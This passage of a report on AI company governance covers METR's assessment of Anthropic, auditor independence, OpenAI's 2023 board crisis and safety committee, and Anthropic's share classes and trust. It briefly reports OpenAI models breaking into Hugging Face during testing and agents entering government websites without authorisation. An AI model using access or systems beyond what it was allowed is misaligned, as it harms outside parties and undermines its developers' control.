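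Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded in November that the new redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up AI research. This is a serious argument, because publishing such methods could increase the risks of faster AI research, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping them from competitors. Anthropic could make METR's work easier to check by letting a second evaluator read the unredacted material and report whether it supports METR's conclusions.

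Redactions are mostly a problem for the public and the company's investors, because the information belongs to Anthropic and it can show all of it to its own directors. Directors have more reason to worry about what the evaluators never examined. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason. But an executive who can cancel part of a check can also keep an embarrassing finding out of the report without redacting anything.

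### Who pays the checker, and who chooses?

Companies have argued about these questions for much longer in accounting, where outsiders have checked the books for well over a century. An American public company has to pay an outside firm to audit its accounts each year, and investors can read the auditor's opinion.

| | Audit of an American public company's accounts | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
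|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The audit committee of the board | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who pays? | The company | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| What is the yardstick? | Detailed accounting rules | METR's own methods and judgement |
| Who decides what the public sees? | Mostly the law | METR for the conclusions, Anthropic for its confidential evidence |
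| Who inspects the checker? | A national oversight board | Nobody has that job |

The American rules for auditors owe a lot to the Enron scandal. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. This was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners who handled Enron's account. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave audit committees the power to hire and pay auditors, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and set up the board that inspects auditors.

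It also made audit firms wait a year before auditing a company whose top finance executives had come from the audit team. AI evaluation has no such rule, although the problem has already come up. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Working inside the company gives evaluators better information but also makes friendships and job offers more likely.

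METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk displeasing one of them. But it can't work without access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies grant it access again. Donors who fund research into the dangers of AI might also prefer an alarming result to a dull one.

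There is good evidence that what auditors report depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring pollution is far easier than measuring the danger of an AI model.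 But the effect is large enough that AI companies should not expect good intentions to make up for letting a company choose and pay its own auditor.

Better rules have not made financial audits reliable. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank directly whether the money was there. METR's reviews also depend heavily on evidence that the developer supplies, and a company determined to deceive METR might well succeed for a while.

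Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, two weeks after KPMG had approved its accounts. KPMG stood by the audit, which covered the previous year's accounts and was not a forecast of whether depositors would withdraw their money. An AI company could likewise satisfy an auditor on every item of a standard and still be unprepared for a danger the standard doesn't cover. Also in 2023, American inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. They deliberately pick some of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result for a profession with detailed rules and a long history.

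### What a safety committee could insist on

Larkfield's board safety committee should therefore hire the outside assessors itself. Managers could object to a test, but only the committee could narrow or cancel one. At Anthropic, a rule like this would have sent the decision to drop the computing check to the directors, though it may have gone to them anyway. The committee should also receive the assessors' draft when the executives do, and meet the assessors without executives present.

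The objections to this are mostly practical. Every outsider with deep access makes a leak more likely. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and several developers already rely on METR, so a blind spot in its methods could mislead more than one board at once. Larkfield could reduce both risks by using two small teams on different questions, each with access only to the systems it needs.

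The cost looks modest by comparison. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about two and a half people, plus the time of the staff who answered their questions. A larger obstacle may be that directors who ask for a frank report then have to act on it. Shareholders could later accuse them of ignoring a written warning that the controls don't work, which would be a red flag under the directors' duty of oversight. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a board not to commission the test, and the board would be free to take that advice under a voluntary accord.

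## What did OpenAI's boardroom crisis show about a board's power?

OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and it did so on 17 November 2023 because it didn't trust what he told it. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### Investors without a vote

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The work needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

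The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary but had no duty to earn a profit for the subsidiary's investors. It could let the business lose money, or even close it, if the mission required. Investors could not vote the directors out, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and OpenAI's directors chose and removed one another. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but did not have a seat on the board.

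OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman worked for the company, as did its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were not employees and held no shares in the company.

### Five days in November

Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but asked him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. According to Fan and Nguyen, Brockman said the only manager who had known of the plan was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board made her interim chief executive.

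By the next day, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring Altman back. On 19 November the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for everyone. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed.

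By 22 November Altman and Brockman had their jobs back, though not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new directors.

The review found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to OpenAI's summary, the board acted within its powers, but Altman's conduct did not make dismissal necessary. The board also acted hastily, without hearing his side or warning important partners. OpenAI published only the summary, and the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

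### What the former directors said under oath

More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of both men and a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

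Toner testified that Sutskever had started the discussions by telling her of serious concerns about Altman. She said the board dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, not over any single act, according to live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

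McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said doubts had been growing about whether the nonprofit's board really oversaw the business, when the stakes for safety were about to rise. Murati, who was never a director, said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

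These witnesses had reason to defend their actions, and they were recalling events from more than two years earlier. Still, Toner's account resembled Murati's, even though Murati had signed the letter against the board. Their testimony makes the review's distinction between trust and safety look less sharp, because directors who no longer trust their main source of information can't oversee safety well, even if they aren't worried about any particular model.

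On 18 May the jury sided with Altman. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so it did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

### Why the dismissal failed

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An engineer who expected to collect $2 million before Christmas had a strong reason to sign the letter, whatever they thought of Altman.

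But money can't explain everyone's choices. Sutskever told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In 2023 it was worth far less but was still a fortune. He voted to dismiss Altman despite that stake, then changed sides three days later. Other employees may have signed because they admired Altman or because everyone around them was signing.

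OpenAI also depended on a single funder, Microsoft, for the money it needed to continue and the computers it used to train its models. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff let several hundred of them threaten to leave together. Without it, they would have had to find new jobs separately or start a laboratory with no computing power.

The employees' threat to join Microsoft also undermined the board's reason for holding out. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". A board devoted to a mission could reasonably believe that if the company had become dangerous enough. But closing OpenAI would have achieved little if the same people went on to build the same technology at Microsoft, whose directors answer to its shareholders.

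Uber's history suggests how much the investors' position matters. In 2017 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned after several large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees petitioned for his return, but no investor offered to hire them all, as Microsoft later did for OpenAI's staff, and Kalanick did not get his job back. The comparison is rough, because the petitioners were a small minority of Uber's employees and Kalanick had been through months of public scandal.

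Better preparation might have helped OpenAI's directors. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so the board had time to find a successor who would stand by its decision, but its first choice was soon leading the revolt. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. The directors had some reason to tell few people, since an early leak would have let Altman organise his supporters first, but that did not justify acting before they had settled on a successor.

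The board's public case was also weak. Employees had one vague sentence about candour, while McCauley testified that Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning them to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors could have described how they learned of ChatGPT. They may have stayed silent because they feared a defamation suit or wanted to protect executives who had complained in confidence. But their silence left employees and investors unable to judge whether the dismissal was worth the damage.

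One crisis can't show how much each of these problems contributed. The shares and Microsoft's offer probably mattered most, because they gave employees both a reason to revolt and the means. A full public explanation would not have removed either, but it might have persuaded some people to wait a few days. The directors could have written one in an afternoon, which was not enough time to undo years of fundraising decisions.

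### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep that control in place. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

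The Foundation received 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors regardless of the size of its stake. It can also remove directors, but the agreement with California does not describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders could have a say in removals.

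The main conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reviewed how well OpenAI had kept to them. A second critical review, the *OpenAI Report Card*, came after the agreement's first year.

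| Condition | What was publicly known in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors | In force |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission, never shareholders' profits | In the company's charter; critics doubt that OpenAI followed it before the Hugging Face break-in |
| The chair of the safety committee sits only on the Foundation's board, and may attend the company's board meetings | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, holds the post |
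| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign in September of any staff dedicated to oversight |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress towards the mission | No report by September |
| California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control | No such change known |

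The rule about considering only the mission is unusual. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' interests against other people's. Under OpenAI's rule, the cost to shareholders would not be a lawful reason for its directors to refuse to delay a dangerous model.

### What the safety committee can stop

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, OpenAI made the committee independent, with Kolter as chair and without Altman, and gave it authority to delay a release until its safety concerns were met.

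The 2025 agreements went further, letting the committee require safeguards or stop a release even if a model meets all of OpenAI's own safety thresholds. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Kolter said this power covers far more than catastrophic risks. For example, the committee could block a chatbot because its poor design might harm people's mental health.

This helps explain why accounts of the committee's role differ. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can veto a decision to release, but it does not run the process.

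It is less clear whether the veto covers models that OpenAI is still testing. The agreements refer to halting a "release", and the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. But California's memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety in both development and deployment, and that right could well cover a dangerous test. OpenAI has not published the contract between the Foundation and the company that contains the details.

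### Has the committee used its power?

Kolter testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had also held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever executives bring it. But Kolter did not name the models or give dates, so it isn't known whether either delay happened in 2026. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

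OpenAI said in July that the committee was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026). Whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings is unknown. These included an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

According to Beaumont, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra came a week later. OpenAI did not attribute either decision to the committee, though the committee may have been involved in private. The two requests in Kolter's testimony therefore remain the only formal uses of the committee's power on the public record.

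### Is the new structure stronger?

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, argued that the agreements require OpenAI to put safety and security first. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

The best argument for the new structure is that it gives directors a less drastic option than dismissing the chief executive. In 2023 the board already had the legal authority to forbid a release, but it couldn't block a product it learned about from Twitter. Now OpenAI's leaders have to brief the committee before major releases. Delaying one model by a month is unlikely to make hundreds of employees resign, and it wouldn't force them to choose between the board and Altman.

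Christiano's appointment also gave the committee a member with deep expertise who is unlikely to treat a safety review as a formality. On the day he joined, he published personal estimates that put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years.

The attorneys general can also enforce the agreements from outside. California's attorney general has since sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has tested that allegation yet, but the Foundation's directors can no longer assume that only the company will have to answer for failures inside it.

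Critics reply that the Foundation's control exists mostly on paper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two companies that are large customers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

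The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI, and the mission-only rule does not change that. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $14 billion on its shares alone, compared with the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. Its directors could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity because it pays for more medical research. That belief would make it easier for them to approve a model whose safety was in doubt.

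Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has nearly the opposite worry. He thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board was in 2023, so a future group could take another drastic step that harms investors and its own cause (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). He also thinks the dismissal backfired, because Altman stayed while the directors and many of the researchers most concerned about safety left. This is largely right, though D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal, kept his seat and later joined the safety committee.

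Some of the pressures that defeated the old board have eased. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). But employees' shares now matter even more, because investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, about ten times its 2023 valuation.

The new structure therefore looks stronger for routine decisions, such as whether to hold a model back for more tests, but it may be no stronger in a serious confrontation. If executives defied the committee, the Foundation could go to court or replace the company's directors. However, nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would have to vote either to remove themselves or to dismiss Altman again.

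## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's seven co-founders and an outside trust share the power to appoint its directors, whereas OpenAI's directors are appointed by its Foundation alone. The founders can win almost any shareholder vote, but the trust chooses most of the directors, who can outvote the founders' side on the board. People who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026 can't overrule either group.

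Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose alongside the interests of shareholders and other people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to prepare for the share sale, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Delaware law gives directors a lot of freedom in striking this balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and at a listed company as large as Anthropic, those suing must together own at least $2 million of stock. A town harmed by one of Anthropic's models could not bring such a case, which means the purpose protects outsiders mainly if the directors believe in it. It therefore matters who picks the directors.

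### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has separated the right to vote from the right to a share of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Special powers | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | None, but usually becomes Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires it | Yes |
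| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own together (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few specified matters | No |

The number of votes attached to the founders' single Class F share rises and falls with the number of Class A shares, so selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute the founders' voting power. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes.

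If a shareholder proposed that Anthropic delay its next model by a year, and every Class A share was voted in favour, the proposal would still lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' actual majority is larger than 50.1%, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together made up roughly a tenth of the company before the offering.

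Outside shareholders can decide a general vote only if the founders disagree. When a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders voted 60% to 40% for the delay, the final result would be the same, and the proposal would pass.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. If only three founders were left, any two of them would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the vote.

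Some of the largest owners have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites figures from the final prospectus showing that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which carry no general vote. These companies can still have influence through their contracts. Google, for example, has promised Anthropic another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. There is no evidence that Google or any other supplier has used such an agreement to pressure Anthropic.

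### The trust and its directors

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. At first it could elect one of the company's five directors, and this was to rise in stages to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by people who helped design the trust, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The board now has seven seats. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to fill four of them, although one of the four needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. The founders decide the other three through the general vote.

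When Anthropic announced a new trustee in June, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is mostly indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), an unsigned reading of the October filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought the company was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace them with people who would. Four directors acting together could block the release or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but they could not remove him from the board, because the founders control his seat.

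The trust also has some more direct powers, including its say over risk reports that rely heavily on what rivals are doing. The charter in force before the share sale also required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes this rule and suggests it was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further, reporting that the trust can block major decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

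Four people held the trust's five places in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security.

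Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires that only independent directors handle nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic has used this exemption to give an executive a role in choosing directors.

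In October, the trust's own directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected under the old charter.

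The board had only six members because the trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could normally break a tie. If Amodei and his two colleagues had wanted to release a model and the trust's three directors had objected, Amodei's side would have won.

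There is no publicly known case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. Trustees and executives may have settled disagreements in private, executives may have dropped plans they expected the trust to reject, or the two may never have seriously disagreed. So there is less evidence that the trust restrains Anthropic's executives than that the safety committee restrains OpenAI's. The committee's chair has testified to two formal requests for delay.

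### Who can change the trust?

The 2023 design let a supermajority (well above half) of shareholders change the trust, including its power over directors, without the trustees' consent. Its designers called this a failsafe to protect shareholders from the trustees. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic explained at the time that this was because experience would reduce the need for changes while the stakes grew.

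Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page that an AI model checked against the source, puts one threshold in an earlier charter at 85% of the voting power from November 2025. By September 2026 the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, loops found. It allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any other way to end the trust would have to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret.

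The share sale made the founders and employees much more important. In September 2026 Anthropic was planning to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). These votes became the Class E shares. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The 85% figure comes from a charter that Anthropic has replaced, so the final prospectus is a better source for the exact majority.

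The founders' Class F share could give them a veto over a shareholder failsafe that once let investors act against the trustees. Other investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't form a majority without the founders. If the old 85% threshold still applied and counted the Class F share, the founders could block any change by themselves. To push a change through, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

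Employees' votes would matter most in a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's staff had no vote, but they reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's trust had its directors dismiss Amodei, the founders could ask employees to vote with them to overrule the trust. Employees could refuse, which limits the founders' power. But many employees own Anthropic stock and all of them work for its executives, so they wouldn't be neutral in a dispute between the executives and the trust.

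### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author, Reiter, worry that people who guard a company's mission may have too much power, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk".

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board, which mostly chose its own members. In 2021, after pressure from that board, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. In 2022, Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the territories.

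Applied to an AI company, the argument has five steps:

1. Investors supply the money, but guardians with no financial stake have the final say.
2. Investors can't dismiss the guardians for a bad decision.
3. Guardians with good intentions can still misjudge what will help the mission.
4. They may therefore do great harm to the company without helping the mission, and may even set it back.
5. Investors who foresee this will pay less for shares or demand a different structure, which makes it harder for the company to raise money for its mission.

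If all this is right, a large majority of investors should be able to remove the guardians. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

The third step is hard to dispute, since being careful about AI doesn't make anyone good at running a company. The fourth is plausible, but the examples are debatable. Supporters of the Ben & Jerry's boycott could say taking a public stand was part of the mission, whatever happened to sales. In the Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI cases, the people with money and staff got around the guardians even though they had no legal power to dismiss them. This suggests guardians have less power in practice than on paper, although a fight with them can still be very expensive.

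Evidence for the fifth step is weaker. Fried thought OpenAI's structure might make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. Anthropic's structure did not stop it from raising about $81 billion in its public offering, one of the biggest share sales in history, not counting the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. The share price had risen from $83 to $88.91 by the close on 20 November. Investors may have accepted the trust only because they badly wanted to own shares in an AI company, and nobody knows what they would have paid without the trust.

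A more basic difference between ice cream and frontier AI is who is harmed by a mistake. Owners lose money if a guardian wrongly stops a product, but people who never bought a share could lose far more if executives wrongly release a dangerous model. Giving investors a way to remove the trust would protect them from a mistaken delay, but it would also let them remove the trust when the delay was right. This matters most when a release is very profitable, because investors would then be keenest to use the power.

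Fried and Reiter made their comparison before the share sale. If investors now need the founders' support to end the trust, the main advantage they saw in Anthropic's structure is much weaker. The founders have billions of dollars in the company, so they would lose money if the trustees made a foolish decision. But they also run the business that the trustees are supposed to check.

### Is the trust too weak?

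Other critics have the opposite complaint, that the trust is too weak to resist the company. Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, they pointed out that shareholders could remove its powers without the trustees' consent and that outsiders didn't know how large a majority this would take. If trustees expect to lose their powers when they oppose a profitable decision, they may not oppose it.

The criticism was harder to answer because in October 2026 neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement between the trust and other shareholders was public. The voting agreement could, for example, limit whom the trust may appoint, and loops argued that Anthropic should publish both documents. The critics may have overestimated the company's power to get rid of the trust, but Anthropic could have settled the question by releasing the agreements.

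The trust has also been slow to use the powers it clearly has. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027. Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed whether it had done so and answered "Kinda". The trust's directors became a majority when Narasimhan was appointed in April 2026, but they lost it when Kreps resigned the next month. The trustees could fill that vacancy themselves, so it is hard to blame Anthropic's executives for it.

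Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its members' backgrounds support that view. Bernanke is an expert on financial crises, and Stubbs could probably follow a technical argument about a model's risks, but none of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the trust's first members, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Trustees can hire experts, and people from other fields may be less likely to share the assumptions of the executives they supervise. But if the company and an outside evaluator disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees and the two members of the board's safety committee would have to rely heavily on other people's judgement.

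The trust's designers responded to the charge that it was weak by saying it was an experiment, and that someone had to be able to correct the problem if its rules turned out badly or the trustees behaved unreasonably. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes and intended the shareholders' override for cases where they wouldn't. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so executives can't win them over by promising a higher share price.

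This was a good answer in 2023, when the trust was untested and had only one seat, but it is less convincing now. The original failsafe protected investors from the trustees, and a high threshold made it hard to use. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, so the people it is supposed to check need only persuade their own staff. Anthropic's founders, whom the company's filing described as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", may well use this power responsibly, but the trust was created to avoid relying on that.

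When all four of its seats are filled by directors who agree, the trust can control any ordinary board decision, including whether to release a model, so critics would be wrong to say it has no power at all. It would be weaker in a long fight with the founders. Filling every seat with people willing to say no would help it more than issuing another statement of purpose.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

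Founders often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. This doesn't show that founder control improves results, because investors are so eager to buy into the most promising companies that their founders can insist on extra votes.

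Outsiders have a better chance of stopping the founders at Anthropic than at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, because Anthropic's founders can fill only three of seven board seats and have to agree with one another first. Mark Zuckerberg holds around 60% of the votes at Meta. If his directors thought a model he wanted to release was too dangerous, he could replace all of them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. The founders' special shares at Meta and Alphabet carry ten votes each. Elon Musk has voting control of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

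Anthropic's founders are unusually secure in another respect, because they can keep control without keeping a large financial stake. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin would lose votes if they sold enough of their special shares. Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and could give away as much as 98% without losing their say over the Class F share. A founder who did so would have less reason to rush out a model for profit, but would also lose less money if a bad decision ruined the company. Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians would then apply to the founders as well.

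## Do investors push AI companies towards caution or towards speed?

Investors mostly push AI companies towards speed. Shareholders profit when a model succeeds, but if one causes a disaster, they can't lose more than the value of their shares. Investors who own shares in nearly every company have more reason to want caution, because a big enough disaster would damage their other holdings too, but so far they have done little to push for it.

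Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, is worth $100 billion. Its executives propose a project with a 99% chance of making $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, which would bankrupt the company. On average, shareholders gain $9.9 billion from the chance of success and lose $1 billion from the 1% chance of losing a $100 billion company, so they can expect to gain $8.9 billion. Society can expect the same $9.9 billion gain but a $20 billion loss, which leaves it $10.1 billion worse off.

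Suppose $1.5 trillion of the harm would fall on listed companies, including Larkfield. Many pension funds own roughly the same share of each listed company. Together, investors like these would also expect to lose money.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Result | The project is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's shareholders | $9.9 billion | $1 billion | $8.9 billion gain | about 9% |
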